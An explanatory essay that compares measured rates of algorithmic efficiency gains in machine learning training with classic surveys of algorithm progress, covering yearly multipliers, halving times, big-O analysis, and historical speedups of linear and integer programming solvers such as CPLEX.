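# How fast machine learning algorithms improve, compared with classic studies of algorithm progress

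## What an algorithmic efficiency gain is and how a yearly rate is worked out

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem on a computer. A better algorithm reaches the same result with less computation, and over decades such savings can rival those from faster machines. In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs acquire their behaviour from examples, researchers often estimate that the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor of two to three each year as algorithms improve. Other computer scientists had measured progress on older problems long before. Comparing the two records helps show whether machine learning algorithms are improving unusually fast or about as fast as other algorithms have.

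In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US President wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the council's evidence came from a single kind of problem, and that nobody knew whether that problem was typical. The machine learning figures have a similar weakness, since most come from recognising images and predicting text.

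Six kinds of problem recur in this literature. Linear programming means choosing values for many quantities to minimize a total, such as the cost of running a refinery, within given limits, where the total and the limits are all linear functions of the quantities. Integer programming is harder because some of the quantities must be whole numbers. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables makes a logical formula true; engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs. A chess engine picks moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions at the end of them. Integer factoring means finding the prime numbers whose product is a given whole number, and RSA encryption is secure only as long as this stays hard for large numbers. Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers in a large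 mathematical function, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples.

### Three sources of better results

A program can do better this year than last because the hardware is faster, somebody spent more on hardware, or the method improved. Only the last is algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for AI, computation per dollar grows roughly 1.5× a year, spending 2.5× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. Multiplying these gives 11.25× a year, which the paper rounds down to 10×.

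Hardware and spending together produce the growth in training compute, the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.) Multiplying training compute by the algorithmic gain gives effective compute, the amount of computation the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance. How much each factor contributes is far from settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 5× a year for the training compute of the largest models and 2× to 6× for algorithms.

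Training prices are a poor measure of algorithmic progress because they also reflect hardware, how fully it is used, and market conditions. Hernandez and Brown (2020) report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the FLOPs needed to train an image classifier to a given accuracy fell about tenfold in four years. Entrants in a public competition with the same accuracy target cut the dollar cost 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in under a year. Newer chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip all contributed to the drop in cost.

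In machine learning, even what counts as a "method" is not clear-cut. The research group Epoch AI counts better training data together with better algorithms, and it has published an argument in its newsletter that data may account for most of the measured gain. Linear programming solvers don't learn from data, so the older studies have no equivalent of this gain.

### What counts as the same result

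An algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same result. If the old method takes 600 operations and the new one takes 200, the gain is 3. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the same result.

For a linear program, a SAT formula or a number to factor, analysts judge a solver by how much computation it needs to reach the right answer. Theory can sometimes supply that amount without any experiment. A crude sorting method needs on the order of n² steps for a list of n items, while quicksort needs on the order of n log n on average. Even in this textbook case, the gain depends on the size of the problem. For a million items, the two methods need roughly 10¹² and 2 × 10⁷ steps, a gain of about 50,000, but for a thousand items the gain is only about 100.

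Training a neural network has no single correct result. Nobody can say in advance how many training steps a network will need to recognise photographs well, or prove that a trained network is the best possible. Hernandez and Brown therefore measured how much computation different designs needed to reach the same accuracy. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that started the boom in image recognition in 2012, and found that by 2019 newer designs could match it with 44 times less computation. Chess is an intermediate case. Perfect play exists in principle, but no engine can compute it from the opening position, so analysts compare engines by the ratings they earn in games.

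Choosing a target score is more arbitrary than requiring a correct answer. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) explains that if the target is low, old models can reach it with slightly more computation, so newer methods look unimpressive. If it is high, old models might need an arbitrarily large amount of computation to reach it, and the gain becomes enormous or undefined. Hernandez and Brown's 44× gain starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over its predecessors. They suspect that the larger part of progress is hidden in this way. The same problem arises in solver tests when an old program doesn't finish within the time limit.

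Studies also measure computing effort in different units. Sherry and Thompson count the steps an algorithm needs in theory. Rerun studies, in which old and new programs solve the same problems on the same machine, usually count seconds. Machine learning studies mostly count FLOPs, so they miss some savings that would show up in running time, such as those from code that keeps the chip busier. This makes their figures more conservative in this respect.

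### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turn the comparison round and ask how much more computation the old method would need to match the new one. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and record its performance.
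2. Apply the new method at the same C and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that better performance.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

If a model trained with the new method performs as well as one trained with the old method on five times the compute, the efficiency gain is 5. Both methods must make the best use of their compute, or the ratio will partly reflect a poor setup of the old one.

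*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method matches it with C/f(C). For instance, if f(10²⁰) = 8, a model that took 10²⁰ FLOPs with the old method takes 1.25 × 10¹⁹ with the new one. This definition holds the old method's compute fixed, whereas Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's. The two definitions give the same answer when f is constant.

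Whether f is constant depends on how each method responds to more compute. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or training compute, makes this easy to see. (Loss is a language model's average error in predicting text; lower is better.) Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is A·C^(−a) under the old method and B·C^(−b) under the new. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

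f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

If the exponents a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If b is larger, the gain is scale-dependent, meaning it grows with compute, as in the sorting example above. If b is a third larger than a, the gain f grows as the fourth root of C, so a training run with 10,000 times more compute has a gain ten times larger.

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, a yearly rate can show progress even in years when nobody invents anything. Suppose the new method arrives in the first year, nobody invents anything afterwards, and analysts evaluate f at a training budget that quadruples every year. The gain over the old method then grows by a factor of 4^(1/4), or about 1.4, each year, although progress measured against the new method is zero. Gundlach and colleagues argue that something like this has happened with language models. A rate therefore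 means little unless the reader knows the reference algorithm, the older method against which the analyst measures the gain.

The compute in these definitions is training compute. Developers train a model once, using a great deal of compute, and then may run it billions of times, which is called inference. A classic solver has no such division, because each new problem needs a fresh run. Hernandez and Brown focus on training because they care more about which systems people can build than about what those systems cost to run. In the few cases they could check, the compute needed for inference fell at a similar pace. After five years, one design matched AlexNet with 18 times less computation per image. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise estimates that algorithmic progress lowered the price of running openly available language models by 3.22× a year, though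 the 90% interval is 1.54× to 6.75×.

A technique can also reduce the compute needed for training while increasing the compute needed to run the model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that prompting a model to work "step by step" improves results on many tests by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would. It requires no further training, but each answer takes about ten times as much compute to produce. A study that measures only training compute would count the improvement and leave out the extra compute used for each answer.

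### Yearly multipliers and halving times

Studies cover different spans, so a total gain needs converting to a yearly rate before anyone can compare it with another. If the total gain is G over t years, the yearly multiplier is

m = G^(1/t),

and the halving time, the number of months in which the computation needed for a fixed result falls by half, is

T = 12 ln 2 / ln m.

In the other direction, m = 2^(12/T).

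For the image-recognition result, G is 44 and t is 7, so m = 44^(1/7), or about 1.7× a year. The second formula gives a halving time of a little over 15 months. Hernandez and Brown report 16 months, which also rounds to 1.7× a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of nine months for image recognition is equivalent to about 2.5× a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports a halving time of eight months, or about 2.8× a year.

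Authors state these rates in several ways. Sherry and Thompson subtract one from the multiplier and give the result as a percentage, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses natural logarithms. The table converts between them.

| Halving time | Yearly multiplier | Growth per year | Natural-log rate | Total gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 41% | 0.35 | 32× |
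| 16 months | 1.68× | 68% | 0.52 | about 180× |
| 9 months | 2.52× | 152% | 0.92 | about 10,000× |
| 8.4 months | 2.69× | 169% | 0.99 | about 20,000× |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 183% | 1.04 | about 33,000× |

The last column shows why rounding matters. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 8.4 months, which other writers often quote as "3× a year". Over ten years, 8.4 months compounds to a gain of about 20,000×, while 3× a year compounds to 59,000×. Uncertainty in the rate also compounds. Erdil and Besiroglu give a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for their nine-month estimate, which is equivalent to yearly gains of 8× to 1.4×.

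The formula can give a misleading rate when the two dates are very close together. Epoch AI describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Annualised, that is 5¹², or about 244 million-fold a year, which Epoch AI rightly treats as an artefact. Over long periods, the formula can hide uneven progress. Sherry and Thompson observe that classic algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps. A tenfold gain in one year followed by nine years without improvement averages 1.26× a year, although no single year improved at that rate.

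### A hardware baseline

Most of these studies compare algorithms with hardware, usually using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 1.41× a year, or 41%. At that rate, the number of transistors would have grown 11× over the seven years in which image recognition gained 44×.

Processor performance has not grown at a constant rate. Sherry and Thompson use SPECint, a set of benchmark programs that tests how fast a processor handles ordinary whole-number work, with results from 1978 to 2017. The blog Shape of Code (2026) fitted a growth rate to each version of the benchmark and found 26.2% a year for the 1992 version, falling to 10.5% for the 2017 one. An algorithm could therefore improve faster than hardware in the 2010s at a rate that would have been too slow to do so in the 1990s. AI chips have improved faster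 recently, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The Moore's law figure of 1.41× is thus close to the recent rate for AI chips and above the rates for ordinary processors. At the Moore's law rate, an eight-month halving time means that the computation needed halves three times in the time hardware performance doubles once.

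## Surveys across many families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson wanted to know whether linear programming, the problem behind the claim by the President's council, is typical of algorithms in general. They took their sample of problems from textbooks so that it would not be selected for fast progress. They compared the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science departments, selected the eleven subfields with the most overlap, and chose one widely used textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. Some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades, so the total was 57 textbooks.

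Sherry and Thompson listed every problem that a textbook author thought important enough to discuss, as long as at least one research paper had tackled it. This condition excluded teaching puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. That left 113 algorithm families, each consisting of all the algorithms that solve the same problem. Merge sort and bubble sort, for instance, belong to the sorting family, which has 18 members. Sherry and Thompson traced the history of each family through more than 1,137 research papers.

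*A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) lists each family individually. The list includes linear programming and integer factoring, but not SAT, integer programming, chess or neural network training. Each family counts once, so drawing a line on a screen has the same weight as linear programming, regardless of how much of the world's computing each uses.

### Big-O notation and the rule for counting a gain

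Big-O notation describes how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, n. An algorithm takes O(n²) time if, for some constant C and all large enough n, it never needs more than C·n² steps. A simple method for sorting n filenames might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, which is 500,500 steps for 1,000 filenames. Theorists drop the factor of one half and the smaller term and write O(n²), because sorting ten times as many files still takes about a hundred times as many steps. Running times that stay below some fixed power of n, such as O(n), O(n log n) or O(n³), are called polynomial. With an exponential running time such as O(2ⁿ), each additional item doubles the work.

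Sherry and Thompson count a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers its family's worst-case asymptotic time, which is the growth rate of running time on the hardest inputs of each size. They chose the worst case because it requires no assumption about which inputs people will have, and because most papers report it. A program that runs ten times faster with the same growth rate doesn't count. Quicksort doesn't count as an advance on crude sorting methods either, because it also needs on the order of n² steps on unlucky inputs. Merge sort does count, because it never needs more than O(n log n). The average family has eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm.

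The gain from an improvement is the ratio of the old and new algorithms' step counts at a chosen problem size n. Sherry and Thompson ignore all years before 1940 when they convert gains to yearly rates, because otherwise methods from ancient Greece would have rates close to zero.

For example, replacing an O(n²) algorithm with an O(n log n) one yields a gain of n/log₂ n. This is about 100 for a thousand items, as with sorting, and about 33 million for a billion items. If 50 years separate the two algorithms, the improvement is 9.7% a year for a thousand items and 41% a year, the Moore's law rate, for a billion. The same invention can therefore look slow or fast depending on the n the analyst picks.

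Another measure of improvement is how much larger a problem the new algorithm can solve in the same number of steps. In 10¹² steps, an n² algorithm can process a million items and an n log₂ n algorithm about 29 billion. But this measure requires an assumption about how much computing power people have, so Sherry and Thompson kept the problem size fixed.

### How the rates are distributed

In three families, the early and late algorithms were too different to compare. The other 110 form two large clusters, with some families in between. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on problems with a billion items. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Ho and colleagues report a rate of about 2.8× a year for language models, which would fall between the clusters.

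| Problem size n | Improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% a year | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% a year | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% a year | 43% |

Hardware here means processors' SPECint scores from 1978 to 2017. Sherry and Thompson's earlier draft of the survey, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000×, or about 32% a year over 39 years. The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems of about a trillion items or more. The council's statement that algorithms had vastly outpaced processors is therefore right for a minority of families, but wrong for the typical family unless the problem is enormous.

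The draft sorted the algorithms into 128 families instead of 113, but the medians at the three problem sizes were the same, and the shares of families that improved faster than hardware were 17%, 30% and 45%. The exact boundaries between families therefore seem to matter little. Both versions use the same textbooks, though, so their agreement doesn't show whether textbook problems are typical.

### Progress in rare, large steps

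Hardware improved fairly smoothly over these decades, whereas most algorithm families go years without progress and then improve sharply. One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force solution that takes O(n³) time, and soon found an O(n²) one. Michael Shamos followed with O(n log n), and in 1982 Jay Kadane reached O(n). For a list of a million numbers, these steps brought speedups of about 1,000,000×, 50,000× and 20×, or 10¹² in total. That averages 93% a year from 1977 to 2019, but about 250-fold a year over the five years in which the improvements were made. No one has improved on O(n) since 1982, and no one can, because any method has to read all n numbers.

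Jumps have also become less common. In the 1970s, 34% of existing families improved, compared with 7% in the 2010s. From 1940 to 2019, an O(n²) family had an average chance of 0.5% per year of moving to O(n), and an O(n³) family had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to O(n²).

Liu looked for an explanation in lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm for a problem can do better than a certain growth rate. For example, a list of n items has n! possible orders, and each comparison of two items can at best halve the number that remain possible. Any sorting method that relies on comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(n!) of them, which grows as n log n. Merge sort already achieves this rate. Liu collected the best lower bounds for all 113 families and found that 64% had an algorithm that matched the bound, and another 15% had one within a factor smaller than n of it.

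Some of these algorithms are optimal only in a loose sense. Liu includes NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An exponential algorithm for such a problem can improve a great deal and still be exponential. About 15% of the lower bounds also depend on unproven conjectures. Even so, the finding shows that many families in the large cluster that barely improved got a good algorithm early and had no room left for improvement.

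### Where step counts go wrong

Ignoring constants would overstate progress if newer algorithms tended to have larger ones. Only 11% of the papers in the survey give a full step count, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the counts from pseudocode, the informal outlines researchers use to publish algorithms. Counting sort, for example, is O(n), but its pseudocode loops through the data four times, which makes 4n steps. They did this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found nearly identical gains with and without constants. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants shrank by 28% on average.

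That leaves 35% of the families unchecked, and Sherry and Thompson concede that these may be worse. A complicated algorithm is more likely to have a large constant, and it is less likely that anyone has counted its steps. The standard example is fast matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about N³ multiplications to multiply two N × N matrices, while the growth rate of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 is about N^2.376. For matrices with a million entries each (N = 1,000), the formula gives a gain of about 75×. Sherry and Thompson know of no program that uses the algorithm, because its constants are huge. Computer scientists use the term "galactic algorithms" for methods like this, which would be faster only on inputs far larger than anyone has.

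The yearly rates in the fastest cluster have a different problem, which matrix chain multiplication illustrates. The task is to find the order of multiplying a sequence of matrices that takes the fewest multiplications of individual numbers. Liu gives the example of three matrices of sizes 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4. Multiplying the first pair first takes 432 multiplications, while multiplying the second pair first takes 280. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the chain, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole solved the problem in O(n³) time by finding the best order for short stretches and reusing the answers, and in the early 1980s T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced this to O(n log n).

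Suppose for simplicity that brute force takes 2ⁿ steps, that an n³ method replaces it, and that the gain is spread over 50 years. For a chain of 100 matrices, the gain is about 10²⁴, or threefold a year. For 1,000 matrices, it is about 10²⁹², or some 700,000-fold a year, but nobody ever ran brute force on 1,000 matrices, so that computation was never actually saved. "More than 1,000% a year" is therefore better read as a sign that a problem went from impossible to possible than as a speed. The choice of reference algorithm also contributes to these large figures, since the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force one that served mainly as a starting point.

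Sherry and Thompson score improvements as zero in families that stay exponential. At n = 1 billion, going from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ steps would be an astronomical improvement on paper, but the problem would remain far beyond any computer. A score of zero is sensible at the sizes they use. With a budget of 10¹² steps, however, the same improvement raises the largest solvable problem from about 20 items to about 40, so a 35-item problem becomes solvable.

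Worst-case analysis can also overstate the difficulty of exponential problems. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Sherry and Thompson note that problems of this kind are often infeasible at n = 100. Yet Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, mention an exact solution for 85,900 stops, which took 136 years of processor time and some analysis specific to that instance. Real inputs can be much easier than the worst ones, and a worst-case survey doesn't count gains from methods that exploit this difference. SAT and integer programming are also exponential in the worst case, as far as anyone knows, so researchers measure progress on them by running the solvers.

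### Approximate, parallel and memory-saving methods

Sherry and Thompson left out approximate algorithms, which give up some accuracy for speed. For the travelling salesman problem, one such method takes O(n³) time and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. It can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. If approximation had brought gains this large in many families, a survey of exact algorithms would badly understate progress.

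Li and colleagues, from the same group at MIT, checked this on a slightly enlarged set of 118 problems. Only 28 had approximate algorithms the group could analyse, and approximation lowered the growth rate substantially for about a fifth of the 118. With approximation, between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems become solvable in polynomial time, and the share of all problems whose fastest algorithm runs in linear time rises from 35% to 43%.

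To get yearly rates, the group compared the best approximate algorithm with the best exact one and spread the difference over the years since the family's first algorithm. About 85–90% of the problems showed no noticeable speedup, whatever the problem size and the permitted error, while several showed more than 1,000% a year. Among the narrower set of problems with both exact and approximate algorithms, approximation brought immense gains in about a sixth and minimal gains in about half, according to Algorithm Wiki's *Research* page, where the group summarises its studies. Adding approximate methods to the original survey would therefore probably move some stagnant exponential families into the fastest cluster and leave the median roughly where it was.

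Neural networks also give approximate answers. Li and colleagues argue that if so few textbook problems have approximate algorithms with a guaranteed limit on their error, many of the functions that networks learn will probably lack such a guarantee too. This argument concerns reliability and doesn't imply anything about how fast training methods improve.

Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s more problems had seen improvements in parallel algorithms, which divide the work among many processors, than in sequential ones. According to Li and colleagues, the typical speedup is a factor of 10 to 100 on a personal computer and around a million on a supercomputer. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the total number of steps, so most of this speedup doesn't count as an algorithmic efficiency gain, though it matters to users who care about waiting time.

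Step counts differ most from what users experience when it comes to memory. An algorithm that needs n² units of memory fills the 32 gigabytes of a typical computer at n = 64,000, however fast the processor is. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* that for many problems, fetching data takes more time and energy than calculating with it. They worked out the memory needs of more than 800 algorithms, most of which had no previously published analysis. In nearly 80% of the algorithm families, memory use has not improved since the first algorithm. There was often little room to improve, since 84% of the families now have an algorithm whose extra memory grows no faster than the input.

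The remaining 20% improved faster than the access speed of memory chips, which the group estimates has risen by only 3% a year since 2000. Most of them also improved faster than chip capacity, which grew by 24% a year. In 17% of the families, programmers now have to choose between an algorithm that saves time and another that saves memory.

### Grace's survey of measurable domains

The other way to survey the field is to start from problems for which people have kept performance records. Grace (2013) did this in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The domains are SAT, game playing (chess and Go), integer factoring, physics simulations, operations research (mainly linear and integer programming) and machine learning. Grace concludes that, overall, gains from algorithms have been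 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware doubles every two years and the gains are compared on a logarithmic scale, that would be an improvement of 1.19× to 1.41× a year.

The 50–100% range is a rough summary and doesn't cover every domain. Grace's figures run from speedups of 5–15% a year for SAT solvers in competitions to a yearly doubling for integer programming solvers. For factoring, Grace could not separate the effects of algorithms from those of hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50–100% conclusion "with low confidence" and notes that nobody had updated the figures since 2013, although machine learning had sped up in the meantime.

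The textbook survey's results are surprisingly similar. On the same logarithmic scale, the median family's 15% a year at a million items is about half the SPECint rate, and its 28% at a billion items is about nine tenths. This coincidence is weak evidence, however, because a median over 110 families hides the two clusters and the ratio depends on the number of items. At a thousand items, it is only about a fifth.

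Grace found mostly incremental improvement that forms a fairly smooth curve over several years, while Sherry and Thompson found long pauses and large jumps. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counts. A chess engine or a solver gets faster through many small changes to its code, which need not affect its worst-case growth rate. Grace's records include all such changes, while Sherry and Thompson's textbook survey includes only the rare changes that affect that rate.

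*A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy by David Keyes and colleagues, provides the evidence on physics simulations. Its chart of magnetic fusion simulations shows effective computing speed rising exponentially, with better methods contributing about as much as better hardware. Algorithms made a larger difference in the report's example of spin systems, which are simple models of magnetic materials. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of these systems by a factor of 10³ and better algorithms by a further 10⁷, or about 32% and 91% a year respectively.

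Grace is cautious about these figures because Keyes and colleagues were making a case for funding such simulations, which gave them a reason to choose examples with impressive progress. Figures for other algorithms may also overstate typical progress, since people write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and problems with benchmarks may have attracted unusual effort. What is easy to measure may also improve faster than what users care about. For instance, it is easier to track speech recognition in one fixed setting than to track the range of settings in which it works well.

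Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective comparisons, and problems singled out early more than problems chosen after progress had occurred. Grace advises treating many of the estimates as optimistic rather than representative, though an optimistic sample is still useful for judging how fast algorithms can improve at the high end. For firmer numbers, Grace suggests running old programs on modern hardware, which would separate software's contribution from hardware's.

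## Linear and integer programming solvers tested on the same problems

Companies have sold linear programming software since the 1950s, and some old versions still run, so researchers can test old and new programs on the same machine, as Grace recommends. Many of these tests come from Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the solver CPLEX in 1988 and later co-founded its competitor Gurobi.

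### A small linear program

Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012), in *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)*, introduce linear programming with a diet of two foods. In a slightly adapted version, a unit of beans costs 1 and contains 2 units of protein and 1 of carbohydrate, while a unit of potatoes costs 1 and contains 1 unit of protein and 2 of carbohydrate. The task is to find the cheapest diet with at least 4 units of each nutrient. With x units of beans and y of potatoes, the linear program is:

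minimize x + y, where 2x + y ≥ 4, x + 2y ≥ 4, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

On a graph, the permitted diets fill a region with straight edges and corners at (4, 0), (4/3, 4/3) and (0, 4). If a problem like this has a best solution, at least one corner is optimal. Here the optimal corner is (4/3, 4/3), where the diet costs 2⅔. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from one corner to a neighbouring one as long as the cost falls.

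If the shop sells only whole units, rounding both amounts down to 1 leaves the diet short of both nutrients, and rounding them up to 2 raises the cost to 4. The best answer is one unit of one food and two of the other, at a cost of 3. Solvers find such answers by branch and bound. They first solve the problem without the whole-number rule, which shows that no diet can cost less than 2⅔. Then they split the problem into two branches, one with at most 1 unit of beans and the other with at least 2, and solve each as a linear program. Both branches have whole-number solutions that cost 3, so the search ends after three linear programs. Larger problems need repeated splitting, and the number of branches can double with every variable. Linear programming, by contrast, has polynomial-time algorithms.

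### Where the speed came from

Cutting planes are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones. Adding the two nutrient constraints gives 3x + 3y ≥ 8, so x + y is at least 2⅔, and if both amounts are whole numbers, it must be at least 3. With the constraint x + y ≥ 3 added, the cheapest corners are (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the solver doesn't need to branch.

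Presolve simplifies a problem before the search begins. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2017) describes a customer's model with only 51 variables. Branch and bound examined 32 million subproblems in 1.4 days and made no progress. He attributes this to constraints like 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are integers with no upper or lower limit. Branching on x or y can go on forever because there is always another fractional solution further out. Presolve can remove this difficulty by dividing the constraint by 2 and rounding the right-hand side down, which gives x + y ≤ 0.

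The dual simplex method works on a companion problem, the dual, which has the same optimal value. For the diet, the dual is to find the most a seller of pure protein and carbohydrate could charge without being more expensive than food. That price is ⅓ per unit, or 2⅔ for the whole diet. When a solver adds a branch or a cutting plane, the old dual solution remains valid, so the solver can continue from there instead of starting again.

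In the 1990s the dual method also proved faster on many problems solved from scratch, especially with "steepest-edge" rules. These rules choose the direction of greatest improvement per unit of distance, so they need fewer steps. On an airline model with 6,711 variables, CPLEX 3.0 took 27,765 seconds with the original ("primal") simplex method, 2,440 with a plain dual method and 273 with the dual method using steepest-edge rules (Bixby 2022, *Linear Programming*).

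Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the middle of the region instead of following its edges. Each step takes a lot of computation, but a few dozen are often enough. Borndörfer and Grötschel report that on a model with four million variables, the barrier method took 40 steps and 32 minutes, while primal simplex took 2.3 million steps and almost two hours. On another model, primal simplex finished in 31 seconds, while the barrier method was still running after nearly three hours.

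### Linear programming from 1988 to 2004

Bixby (2012) reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster at solving linear programs between 1988 and 2004. Machines became 1,600 times faster over the same period. Algorithms therefore contributed a speedup of 1.66× a year and hardware 1.59× a year, for a combined speedup of more than five million times over the whole period.

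The 3,300× speedup compares the primal simplex method of 1988 with whichever of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier was fastest on each model in 2004. Bixby concedes that this choice is debatable, since a user doesn't know in advance which method will be fastest. But running all three side by side and stopping when the first one finishes takes at most three times as much computation, which would still leave a gain of 1,100×, or 1.55× a year.

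An earlier version of the comparison appeared in Bixby (2002), *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that it found speedups of about 1,000× each from algorithms and machines between 1987 and 2001. Progress was uneven within that period and across models. From 1997 to 2001 the average speedup on 677 models was only 2.3×, but models with more than 500,000 constraints gained over 20×. Progress was also uneven in Bixby (2009), *Real Time Applications*, where a next-day planning model took more than 40 hours with the 1988 version of CPLEX, 18 minutes with the 1994 version and 12 minutes with the 2004 version, a speedup of at least 2.2× a year for six years and then 4% a year for ten.

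### The model that would have taken 82 years

The main example in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the President's council of advisers, comes from Martin Grötschel. According to the report, a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about one minute in 2003. The council splits this 43-million-fold speedup into factors of roughly 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms, or 1.58× and 2.04× a year.

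The 82 years is a calculated figure, probably extrapolated from a run of 29.8 days. Bixby's slides describe what appears to be the same model, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by a hardware factor of 1,000 gives 82 years. If that is the source, the algorithm factor was measured directly. The extrapolation is rather unrealistic, because even in 1999 a model of this size was close to the largest that Bixby's test machine could hold.

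In an earlier version of the slides, Bixby (2015) identifies the algorithm as Dantzig's primal simplex method. If so, the whole gain came from better ways of carrying out a method from 1947, and the textbook survey would not have counted those improvements.

The model that the council called "just one example" was hardly typical. It gained 13 times as much as the average linear program in Bixby's tests over almost the same years, and progress on another model, for next-day planning, was slow. Grace thinks the example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". The council's general claim about algorithms and processors spread anyway. According to UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), the *New York Times* repeated it with a comment from Ed Lazowska, co-chair of the council's working group, that better algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look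 trivial".

### CPLEX and Gurobi on integer programs

In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11 (2007), on identical machines. He drew the test problems from a library of 2,791 real integer programs, mainly by discarding 559 easy ones, 348 duplicates and 22 whose linear programs were too hard. This left 1,852 according to his slides, though his 2012 paper gives 1,892. Every version ran with default settings and had 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) per problem.

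Bixby compared each version with the next, using only problems that at least one of the two had solved. If the other version ran out of time, he counted its time as 30,000 seconds. He took the geometric mean of the speedups for each pair of versions and multiplied the eleven means. The product is 29,530×, or 1.90× a year. The council's report also cites this result, rounded to 30,000×.

Two versions of CPLEX brought especially large gains. Version 3.0 brought nearly 5.5× in 1994, when the dual simplex method matured. Version 6.5 brought more than 10× in 1998, because its developers implemented ideas from about thirty years of published research on cutting planes and related topics that commercial solvers had mostly ignored. Part of the progress Bixby measured in the 1990s therefore came from much older research.

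Multiplying the steps together also gives a much larger speedup than comparing the first and last versions directly. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Andrea Lodi on 1,734 problems, which found a mean speedup of only 67.9×, or 1.30× a year instead of 1.90×. The direct figure is too low because version 1.2 could solve just 15% of the problems within the time limit, while version 11 solved 67%. If a problem would have taken the old version 1,000 hours and takes the new one an hour, the time limit reduces the recorded speedup from 1,000× to about 8×. The chained figure of 29,530× doesn't measure the speedup on any fixed set of problems, because its early steps rest on problems that were easy enough for the solvers of the early 1990s and its later steps include much harder ones.

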